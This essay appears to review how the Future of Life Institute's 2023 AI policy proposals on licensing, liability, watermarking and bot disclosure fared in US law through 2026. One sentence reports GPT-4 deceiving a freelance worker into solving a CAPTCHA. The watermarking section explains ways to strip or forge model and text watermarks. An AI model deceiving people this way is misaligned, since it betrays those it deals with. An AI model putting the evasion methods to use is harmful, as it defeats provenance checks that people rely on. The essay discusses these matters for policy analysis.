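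The lack of an agreed safety test is a bigger problem. A trial of a blood-pressure drug has a defined group of patients and a number to measure. A general-purpose model has no single use, and Hirono pointed out that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Altman's capability tests can show that a model can do something dangerous. If a model doesn't do it during the tests, the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

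Marcus wanted the developer to make a safety case, an argument for why the benefits outweigh the harms. Qualified outsiders would then look for flaws in it. He did not think a fixed test was necessary. He also suggested releasing a model to a million or ten million people before a hundred million. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000, a trial with 3,000 users has only a 3% chance of including a case, while a release to a million would produce about ten, enough for someone to notice. A staged release is a good way to find ordinary harms, but a bad way to find out whether a model helps people make pathogens, since the first case could be a disaster.

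Even a working licensing system can miss flaws. Tegmark used the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to argue that weak oversight can wreck an industry, because the United States then authorised no new plants for over 30 years. But the plant was licensed, and the licensing process had not uncovered that the engineers who designed the faulty part knew of the flaw and had not told their customers. The accident supports the case for FLI's incident records and Marcus's monitoring after release at least as much as the case for requiring permission beforehand.

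### Using the agencies that exist

One alternative to a new agency was to rely on existing regulators. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Should Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books". Britain had ruled out a new AI regulator and was asking its existing ones to apply common principles such as safety and fairness.

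A banking regulator understands loans better than a new AI agency would. Senator Chris Coons replied at the hearing that the existing bodies lacked resources and many of the powers they would need. They also have no clear authority over a model before anyone has decided what to use it for. Tegmark's proposal to leave narrow AI to the existing agencies and assign general-purpose models to a new one deals with this reasonably well. By October 2023, FLI and its critics were closer on this point than the argument about licences suggests.

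### The Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on 29 September 2025 with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, whose laboratories look after the country's nuclear weapons and already employ people with the right clearances. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over what the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

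This is nearly a licence to release, except that the bill, as the two senators introduced it, requires the developer to go through the tests but not to pass them. The department would use what it learned to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within about a year. Congress would then have evidence about which tests work before it decided whether to require developers to pass them, which is a sensible order given how little agreement there was on tests in 2023. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

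### The agency question under Trump

The federal body most like Korinek's council is the testing centre inside NIST that began as the AI Safety Institute, but the resemblance is slight. The centre examines models that developers choose to submit, and it can't set a binding threshold, require an impact assessment or order a company to fix anything. Its small budget also supports Blumenthal's warning about agencies without resources.

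In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules, and to rely on existing agencies and industry standards. President Trump's order that June on voluntary testing does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so California's AI law stayed in force. New York planned an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large AI developers and report on them every year. States have thus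 enacted parts of FLI's recommendation, including the duty to report serious incidents, but none requires a frontier developer to hold a licence.

On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. A few days earlier he had promised to put someone in charge of overseeing the White House Accord. The Force may give companies one official to deal with, which was part of FLI's argument for an agency. But Trump can't give it the power to refuse a company permission to release a model unless Congress passes a law requiring that permission.

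The current bills in Congress are cautious about a federal AI agency and licences for developers. The FRONTIER Act from Jay Obernolte, one of the eight people to whom FLI and Encode Justice addressed their 2023 letter, would license the private verifiers of developers' safeguards, but not the developers. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders, which is its closest provision to the enforcement power Korinek described.

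Both the agency and the licence came up at a hearing in May 2023. Strict licensing, which would let officials reject a frontier model in advance, has got no further in Congress than the Blumenthal–Hawley outline. A requirement that models undergo federal testing before release has got as far as a bill. The companies have voluntarily accepted government testing but not a government veto.

Dario Amodei reopened the question of licensing in November 2026 by proposing a law that would let regulators block a model whose safety had not kept up with its capability. Such a law would need officials with the power to refuse permission, even if that permission was not called a licence. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto any bill that creates such a power, and overriding him would take many Republican votes.

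## Liability for harm caused by AI

FLI's fourth recommendation was that governments urgently adopt rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. A liability law requires no agency or licence. Developers can release whatever they like, but a court can make them pay if a product injures someone. The idea also suited people who distrusted regulators, such as Senator Hawley.

### Who is to blame

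The Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that AI differs from ordinary products because its developers don't fully understand it, it may keep learning after the sale, and customers use it in ways nobody planned. ChatGPT had just gained plug-ins that let it order food and book travel, so its mistakes could do more than mislead a reader. FLI also cited a test in which GPT-4 tricked a freelance worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

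When an AI system causes harm, the developer can blame the business that deployed it, the business can blame the model, and both can blame the user's instructions. FLI also asked whether the AI system itself might be at fault. Holding the system liable would not compensate the victim, because software has no money to pay damages.

Contracts can also shift the cost of harm to the party with the least control over the model. One large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). An injured person who has not signed those terms can still sue the provider, which may then try to recover the money from its customer.

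Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, thinks familiar legal principles can deal with much of this. According to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, he would trace the human choices behind an injury: the developer's goal, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and the monitoring afterwards. A company can be responsible for a known kind of failure even if it did not predict the exact output. For example, a company that knows its chatbot invents drug doses can't excuse itself by saying it did not foresee a particular dose. Hilbert's method helps to identify who contributed to an injury, but a court still needs a rule for dividing the damages among them.

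### Negligence, strict liability and shared liability

Under *negligence*, the ordinary rule for accidents, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under *strict liability*, the victim must prove that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. American law has a milder and a harsher version of strict liability. A manufacturer is strictly liable only if its product was defective, while a company that blasts rock with dynamite is liable for the damage even if the dynamite was not defective.

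*Joint and several liability* applies when more than one defendant is responsible for the same harm. The victim can collect the full sum from any of them, and whoever pays can try to recover the others' shares. Many American states have limited this rule.

FLI wanted, "at a minimum", strict liability for the developers of general-purpose AI and of systems likely to be deployed for critical functions, covering harm to individuals, property, communities and society. It also wanted the law to allow joint and several liability for developers and deployers when harm resulted from a deployment the developer had "explicitly or implicitly authorized".

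FLI did not mention defects, so its proposal resembles the strict liability rule for dynamite. Its reasoning fits that rule badly, because it wanted to impose a cost on developers that fail to exercise "necessary diligence". Negligence law already does that, whereas strict liability also makes diligent developers pay for harm.

In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder develops a general-purpose model. Birch, a small company, uses it with Alder's permission to build an agent that runs cold stores. One night the agent switches off the refrigeration and ruins $10 million of vaccines belonging to Cedar. Alder had tested its model carefully, but Birch had not installed a cheap temperature alarm. Birch can pay only $2 million, including its insurance. If both companies are liable, the court attributes 30% of the harm to the model and 70% to the missing alarm.

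| Rule | Alder pays | Birch pays | Cedar's uncompensated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, as above | $0 | $2 million | $8 million |
| Negligence, if Birch had installed an alarm and it failed through nobody's fault | $0 | $0 | $10 million |
| Strict liability for Alder alone | $10 million | $0 | $0 |
| Both liable, each for its own share | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| Both liable, jointly and severally | $8 million | $2 million | $0 |

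In the last row, Alder pays $5 million more than its share because Birch has run out of money. Otherwise Cedar, which had no say in how either company worked, would bear the loss. The extra payment seems hard on Alder, but Alder could have refused to supply a customer that had neither an alarm nor enough insurance.

The phrase "implicitly authorized" would be hard to apply in court. If Alder sells access to anyone with a credit card, it may have implicitly authorized everything its terms don't forbid. Harm to "society" is also hard to sue over, since widespread propaganda has no single victim to bring the case.

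### The economic argument

A developer that does not pay for accidents has too little reason to prevent them. Suppose a further round of tests costs $5 million and would cut the chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%. The tests would reduce the expected harm by

(0.03 − 0.01) × $500 million = $10 million.

They are worth running, but a developer that is safe from lawsuits saves $5 million by skipping them.

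Negligence law can hold a developer liable for skipping tests if a court learns that the tests existed and finds that a reasonable developer would have run them. That is difficult in a field with few settled practices, where the developer knows far more than the judge. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay for the accident, so it has its own reason to find the best precaution and the court doesn't need to know what that was.

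Under strict liability, the developer also pays for harm that its precautions don't prevent. A 1% chance of a $500 million accident costs $5 million on average, so a developer that expected only $3 million in profit would not release the model. That is the right result if the public gains little from the model. But users may benefit from a product far more than its maker earns, and strict liability can keep some of those products off the market too.

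### Harm too large to pay for

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. If a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm to everyone else is $1 billion, but its own expected loss is only $10 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend no more than about a hundredth of what prevention is worth. This means strict liability works best for moderate accidents, which were the ones FLI worried about least.

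The usual reply is to require developers to buy insurance. Insurers would charge careless developers more, and might inspect a model before covering it. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a common pool after a serious accident. Together, these provide about $16 billion. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan cost well over $100 billion, and Congress decides what happens to losses above the American limit. Insurance would make more money available after an AI disaster and give someone with expertise a reason to check the developer, but no insurer could cover a loss of $1 trillion. Some insurers have also sought permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

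Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has proposed adding punitive damages to smaller cases that came close to a catastrophe. In the example above, the developer could not pay $990 billion of the loss. If near misses were 1,000 times as common as the catastrophe, an extra $990 million in damages for each near miss would restore the missing incentive. The proposal's weakness is that a court would have to estimate that ratio for a catastrophe that has never happened.

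Causation is another obstacle. Suppose 100 people each try to make a weapon, and 10 would succeed without an AI model but 15 succeed with one. The model accounts for a third of the successful attacks, but nobody can tell which ones. A victim normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. The chance that the model made the difference in any one attack is only 5 in 15, so the developer could win every lawsuit. Good records of an attacker's conversations with a chatbot can help, but they can't show what the attacker would have done without it.

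Small developers might also leave the market. A start-up with $3 million can't survive a $10 million judgment, and compulsory insurance might cost more than the company earns. FLI's 2023 proposal had no size threshold. A threshold would protect small developers but would leave some of their victims without compensation.

### Section 230

The first liability bill in Washington after the letter was about the immunity in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. If someone posts a lie about a dentist on Facebook, the dentist can sue the person who wrote it, but usually not Facebook. The protection does not apply to content the company helped create.

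A chatbot writes new sentences, so its developer seems to be at least partly their author. A developer can argue that the user's prompt and other people's writing shaped the answer. Whether the developer counts as an author is still unsettled. Sam Altman told the Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023. It would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims involving generative AI. A victim would still have had to prove negligence or a defect, because the bill would have removed a possible defence without creating a new kind of liability. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

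The two senators' September 2023 framework went further by calling for a right to sue when AI breached people's privacy, violated their civil rights or did other harm recognised in law. It did not specify whether the standard should be negligence or strict liability. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 contained no liability regime. A president can't create a general right to damages without Congress, and the order included the usual clause stating that it created no rights enforceable in court.

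### California's veto

State legislators came closer to imposing a new duty on AI developers. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules, but the bill gave victims no new right to sue. Its standard was much closer to negligence than to the strict liability that FLI had recommended.

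Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their cost and size, although a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. His point about size has force, because any compute limit is only a rough guide to danger. But the bill's exclusion of small models is a reason to widen the duty of care, and its successor, SB 53, dropped that duty altogether.

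California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case.

### The chatbot lawsuits

Meanwhile, families had begun to sue under existing law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech.

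In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage and let most of the case go ahead. The judge said the app's design could be a defective product, but the ideas in a conversation could not. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the decision as an example of courts beginning to treat AI systems as products. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

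Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its defence that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI also invoked Section 230. The case raises both difficulties that FLI had described, because OpenAI can blame the user and says it could not foresee his conduct. The Raines' strongest answer is that a company with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of them to be vulnerable teenagers.

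IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported three more lawsuits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT enabled the attack. She has to connect the chatbot with a crime that somebody else chose to commit, so causation will probably be harder to prove than in a case about a user's own death.

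A suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, shows how lawyers argue that a model's design was defective. They allege that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. OpenAI's public rules for its models don't let users override the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text, but they give less weight to the guidance on medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI points out that it has since withdrawn GPT-4o, the model she used. The allegations are unproven, and the suit joins a coordinated group of product liability claims about GPT-4o.

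In December 2025 the Drug & Device Law Blog (2025) noted that no court had yet ruled on whether a chatbot company was liable. The Hindustan Times' November 2026 round-up mentions no verdict either, so the Raines' suit seems to have still been undecided.

### The AI LEAD Act and FLI's model bills

The lawsuits gave Congress a reason to return to AI liability. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, cites the deaths of several teenagers. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Only the last of these is strict liability, in its milder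 form.

The bill would also make defects easier to prove. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, explains that breaking a safety law would count as a defect and that a court could infer a defect from some kinds of incident. A deployer could ask to be dropped from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). In the invented case, Cedar would have to show that Alder's model was defective, and Birch might avoid paying anything despite the missing alarm, unless it had altered or misused the model. The bill gained more sponsors in March 2026, but as of June, wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* listed no action after the bill's referral to committee.

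FLI has moved towards this approach for ordinary accidents. In July 2026 it published two model bills for state legislatures. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, but only for a model that a court found defective. The court would consider whether a person had a realistic chance to stop the system in time and how well the developer had tested it. Developers would have to keep records of tests, incidents and the model's behaviour for six years. If any were missing, the court could assume facts unfavourable to the developer on the points they would have covered, making a defect easier to prove. The victim would still have to show that the defect caused the harm.

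The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would keep the dynamite rule for disasters, making developers strictly liable for harm such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. It protects small developers by applying only to those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it exempts independent deployers. Neither bill requires insurance, so a catastrophe could still be too large for a developer to pay for. Cedar's $10 million loss would be far too small for the second bill to cover. Under the first bill, Cedar would have to prove a defect to recover the loss from Alder, which FLI had not required in 2023.

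### Agents and the White House

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force, said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*).

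Existing law may not assign liability when an AI agent causes harm. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person "and yet no one could be liable".

Two proposals from October 2026 would address this gap. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. This is a negligence rule that could carry a prison sentence. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is closer to FLI's original recommendation because it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken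 reasonable care. In *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, Wu (2026) describes the draft as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue, and Cedar is such a third party.

Other drafts rely on a duty of care, which is also closer to negligence. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would impose one on developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), and would end Section 230 for everyone. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September, which would also override state AI laws. Its effect on victims would depend on whether they could still sue under ordinary state law, which the families have relied on so far. At least one bill, the RISE Act of 2025, would reduce liability by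 giving developers immunity from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor, makes an error while using their AI.

Courts have moved further than legislators. By December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals, and California's AB 316 removes one defence without creating a new claim. A judge has let a claim over a chatbot's design proceed toward a jury trial, and families have obtained settlements. But a trial judge's early ruling doesn't bind other courts, and other developers can learn little from a confidential settlement about how safe a chatbot has to be. The families have had to argue that the product was defective or its maker careless. No court has applied FLI's stricter rule, under which a developer would be liable even if it had been careful and its model was sound.

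## Watermarks, content labels and leaked models

Two of FLI's recommendations were about tracing AI models and content to their source, which people need to do before they can sue whoever is responsible for harm. People use the word "watermark" for both. A model watermark is a hidden mark in the model itself that lets its owner recognise a stolen or leaked copy. A content watermark is a hidden mark in a model's output, such as a picture or an essay, that lets other people recognise it as AI-generated. FLI wanted governments to make model watermarks compulsory, but for content it asked mainly for research, standards and honest disclosure. American lawmakers have since worked a good deal on identifying AI-generated content but have done hardly anything about marking models.

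### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, as CyberScoop reported. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let people use their newest models only through the companies' own services, so outside users did not have the weights.

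According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Meta still did not know in April who had leaked the model. FLI thought that companies might have too little incentive to protect their models, and that their security was often poor. It argued that if every model carried a mark, a developer could take legal action against the leaker.

FLI called watermarking "effective protection" against theft, wording that closely follows the abstract of the review it cited, *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020). In the body of the review, however, Boenisch writes that a watermark does not prevent theft but can help the owner recognise a stolen copy afterwards. Fear of a lawsuit might stop some researchers from passing on a model, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service, and a watermark cannot remove copies from the internet. The review also covers only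 classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, not language models like LLaMA.

### How to mark a model, and how to lose the mark

Boenisch describes two methods. In the first, the developer writes a string of zeros and ones into the model's parameters. Besides teaching the model to make good predictions, training slightly adjusts certain parameters so that a secret calculation on them produces the string. A large model has more parameters than it needs, so this hardly affects its performance. To check a suspected copy, the owner repeats the calculation, which requires the model file. This is easy if the model is on a public download site, but impossible if a thief keeps the file and sells only the model's answers.

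The second method trains the model to respond oddly to secret triggers. One research team marked an image classifier by training it on abstract colour pictures with random labels. If there are ten possible labels and 20 trigger pictures, an unrelated model will match about two of the 20 assigned labels by chance, while a copy will match nearly all of them. For a language model, the trigger might be a nonsense phrase with a fixed reply. The owner can check for the mark just by asking the model questions, so this method also works on a stolen model that can only be used through a website.

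Everyone knew LLaMA was Meta's model, but Meta needed to know which recipient had leaked it. Neither method could have shown that if every copy had carried the same mark. Each recipient would have needed a copy with a different mark, like a serial number. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, built such a system for groups that train a language model together. In their tests it verified the marks nearly every time, and the marks typically reduced the model's performance by 1–2%. But a mark identifies only the copy, so if a hacker had stolen LLaMA from a university, the mark would have pointed to the university.

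Whoever holds a copy can also damage or hide the mark. The table lists several of the ways in Boenisch's review.

| What the holder does | Why the mark may fail |
|---|---|
| Trains the model further on new data | The marked parameters shift, and the model may forget its trigger responses |
| Cuts out parameters that contribute little | The mark may be in the parameters that go |
| Rounds the parameters to save memory | Rounding can wipe out the small deviations that carry the mark |
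| Trains a new model on the old one's answers | The new model may never learn the mark |
| Screens incoming questions for triggers | The model gives an ordinary answer, so the owner's test fails |
| Adds a second mark | Two parties can now claim the same model |

Boenisch points out that someone with enough data to retrain a model thoroughly has less reason to steal one. This is less reassuring for language models, because adapting one takes a tiny fraction of the data and compute used to train it. People may also destroy a watermark unintentionally, for example by rounding a model's parameters, as hobbyists did within days of the LLaMA leak so that the model would run on a laptop.

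Later research has not settled whether a mark in a language model can survive this treatment. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) calls existing methods of proving ownership fragile when someone trains the model further. According to *SEAL* (2025), aggressive fine-tuning can remove earlier marks. In its own scheme, less than 1% of the mark's bits were wrong after a range of attacks, provided the owner could inspect the parameters. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) warns that a thief can detect and filter the fixed triggers used to check for a mark, and that the check becomes unreliable once the triggers leak. Its method hides the mark in the model's reasoning instead. All three papers find earlier marks weak and report that their own are strong, but each team ran its own tests. A government that wanted to make model watermarks compulsory would still have no agreed method to require.

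### Securing the weights instead

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak, asking how the company had assessed the risks before it distributed LLaMA. But no federal bill or order appears to have taken up FLI's idea of marking the models themselves. Executive Order 14110 defines watermarking as embedding information in "outputs created by AI", which excludes model watermarks.

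The White House tried to prevent leaks of model weights through voluntary commitments from AI companies. In July 2023, companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to employees who needed it for their jobs, and set up a programme to detect insider threats, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The White House's September document, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), adds a promise to store and work with the weights in a suitably secure environment. These measures protect against theft from a company's own servers better than a watermark does, but they might not have prevented the LLaMA leak, because Meta had chosen to send the weights to outsiders.

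Biden's order required the largest developers to report how they protected their weights and called for a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's NTIA recommended monitoring the risks of such models without restricting their publication for the time being. Meta had already stopped trying to limit its models to a small group. It let almost anyone download Llama 2 in July 2023, and marking copies to trace leakers serves no purpose when the company releases the model itself.

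Compulsory model watermarks therefore do not appear to have reached even the first step of uptake in Washington. Weight security reached the third step when companies promised it, and the fourth while Biden's order was in force, because the order required companies to report on it. California's SB 53 has since required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

### Signed records

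FLI's other proposal concerned content. It wanted standards that would let "a reasonable person" find out whether something online was synthetic and whether anyone had altered it, while protecting its creator's privacy. One way is to attach a signed record to the file:

1. A camera or image generator writes down what made the picture and when. Editing programs add their changes later.
2. It computes a hash of the picture.
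3. It signs the record and the hash with a secret key.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature with a matching public key and computes the hash again. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the picture since the signing.

An industry coalition that includes Adobe and Microsoft published a standard for such records in January 2022, more than a year before FLI's paper.

Signed records are a good way to show that an honest photographer's picture is authentic, but they rarely help catch forgers, because anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot. While most genuine pictures also lack a record, a missing one does not show that a picture is forged.

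### A watermark in text

A watermark is harder to discard because it is part of the content. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, January 2023) describes one for text. Before the model writes each fragment, a program uses the previous fragment to divide the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, then makes the green fragments somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows the rule can recreate the halves and count the green fragments.

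Suppose a text has 200 fragments and 160 of them are green. A human writer who knows nothing of the lists would use about 100. The detector measures how unusual the surplus is:

z = (160 − 100) ÷ √(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 8.5.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text as watermarked at z = 4, which takes 129 green fragments out of 200. In their tests on a small model, watermarked texts of that length averaged 159.5 green fragments, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. It would also wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts, so a school system that checked a million honest essays would wrongly accuse about 30 pupils.

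Changing a few words does not remove the watermark. In a text of 1,000 green fragments, someone who replaces 200 can turn at most 400 red, because each fragment also determines the lists for the next one. The remaining 600 green fragments still give a z of 6.3. Having another model rewrite the whole text is a more effective way to remove the watermark. Watermarking is also weak on predictable text, such as computer code or a famous quotation, where the model has little choice of words. After "Barack" it will nearly always write "Obama", whichever list the word is on.

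More recent evidence is mixed. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind uses a related method, SynthID-Text, in its products. Google tested it on nearly 20 million answers from its Gemini chatbot and reported in 2024 that users did not find the marked answers worse. But researchers at ETH Zurich showed the same year that, for under $50 in queries, an attacker could work out enough of the rules behind leading text watermarks to remove or fake the mark more than 80% of the time. A forger could use a fake mark to make a person's own writing look machine-made.

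Someone can avoid the watermark more simply by running a leaked or published model on their own computer and leaving out the step that favours green fragments. Content watermarks therefore depend on companies keeping control of their models, the problem FLI's other recommendation was meant to address.

### The pledge and the order

AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces the July 2023 promise to develop ways for users to know when content is AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system". The detailed terms were narrower and covered only audio and visual content, so text from ChatGPT, such as essays and emails, was exempt. Companies also promised tools to check whether their own systems had made a particular file. The watermark had to identify the service or model but not the user, which met FLI's concern for privacy.

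Section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110 gave most of the work to the federal government and did not require private companies to label anything. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on methods for tracing, labelling and detecting synthetic content, then another 180 days to write guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own official material. If each office had used all its time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

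NIST finished the first step, a report, in November 2024. It had released a draft on 29 April and taken comments until 2 June, according to NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The final report found that no single technique would be enough. That finding fits the evidence on signed records and watermarks, and is a reason to be wary of a law that relies on only one of them.

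### The labelling bills

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than FLI, which had asked for standards on content rather than a label on everything. Representative Ritchie Torres introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (2023) on 5 June. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that the bill would require every output of generative AI to carry the sentence "Disclaimer: this output has been generated by artificial intelligence". That would include a translated menu or a few lines of code, and people soon stop reading a warning they see everywhere. The last action listed in LegiScan's *AI Disclosure Act of 2023* (2023) is a referral to a subcommittee four days after the bill was introduced.

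Senators Brian Schatz, a Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Republican, wrote a more careful bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2023* (2023). It covered content only if AI had materially changed what a reasonable person would take from it. Text would need a notice, and pictures, video and sound would need a visible or audible notice and hidden data on which tool made them and when. A developer would have to cut off users who removed the labels, which is possible with an online service but not with a model on someone's laptop. Actors', teachers' and writers' unions supported the bill, according to Axios' *Schatz, Kennedy roll out AI labeling bill* (2023), but it never left committee.

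Schatz tried again in June 2026, this time with the Republican John Curtis. The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) keeps the visible label and the hidden data, and adds duties for online platforms. Developers would have to ensure that users and platforms could detect their content without undue expense. Platforms would have to show a label on any content that carried the hidden data, and could not remove the data. They would also have to try to counter the "liar's dividend", the advantage a liar gains when he can dismiss a genuine recording as a fake.

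The 2026 bill also bans selling tools made to remove or fake labels, with damages of up to $25,000 per violation and three times that for repeat offenders. It exempts researchers who test the labels in good faith. The bans don't seem to cover someone who crops out a label and posts the picture without making money from it. A picture from a model that doesn't mark its output would also appear unlabeled on a platform, and viewers might trust it more because it has no label.

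The new bill does not yet require labels on text. Music Business Worldwide's *US senators revive bill that would force AI-generated audio, video and images* explains that a working group led by NIST would study text first. That is sensible because people can easily remove text watermarks. But the Authors Guild, quoted by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), welcomed the bill because readers deserve to know whether a person or a machine wrote what they are reading, and the bill does not yet require that disclosure. Like the other pending bills, this one will lapse in January 2027.

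Congress had acted on synthetic media before the letter. The Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act of December 2020 directs NSF and NIST to support research on such media and ways to detect it, but does not require labels. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. It addresses a serious harm but does not help people tell real media from synthetic media in general.

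California went further with its AI Transparency Act of 2024. Companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users must put hidden data in the pictures, video and sound it makes, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool for checking files. A later amendment delayed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027 and for camera and phone makers from 2028. Like the federal pledge, the act does not cover text.

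Labels and provenance reached the third step of uptake in July 2023, through a promise that covered only audio and visual content. The executive order moved them to the fourth step, but only by assigning work to federal agencies. Mandatory labels remain at the second step in Congress, though California has enacted them.

### Talking to a chatbot

FLI also wanted more "bot-or-not" laws, which require disclosure when a person is dealing with a machine. Its American example was a narrow California law, in force since 2019, that forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law would not cover a chatbot used only for companionship.

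States have since filled that gap. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled. Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. In Congress, both versions of the Labeling Act would require chatbot disclosure, so this idea has reached the second federal step.

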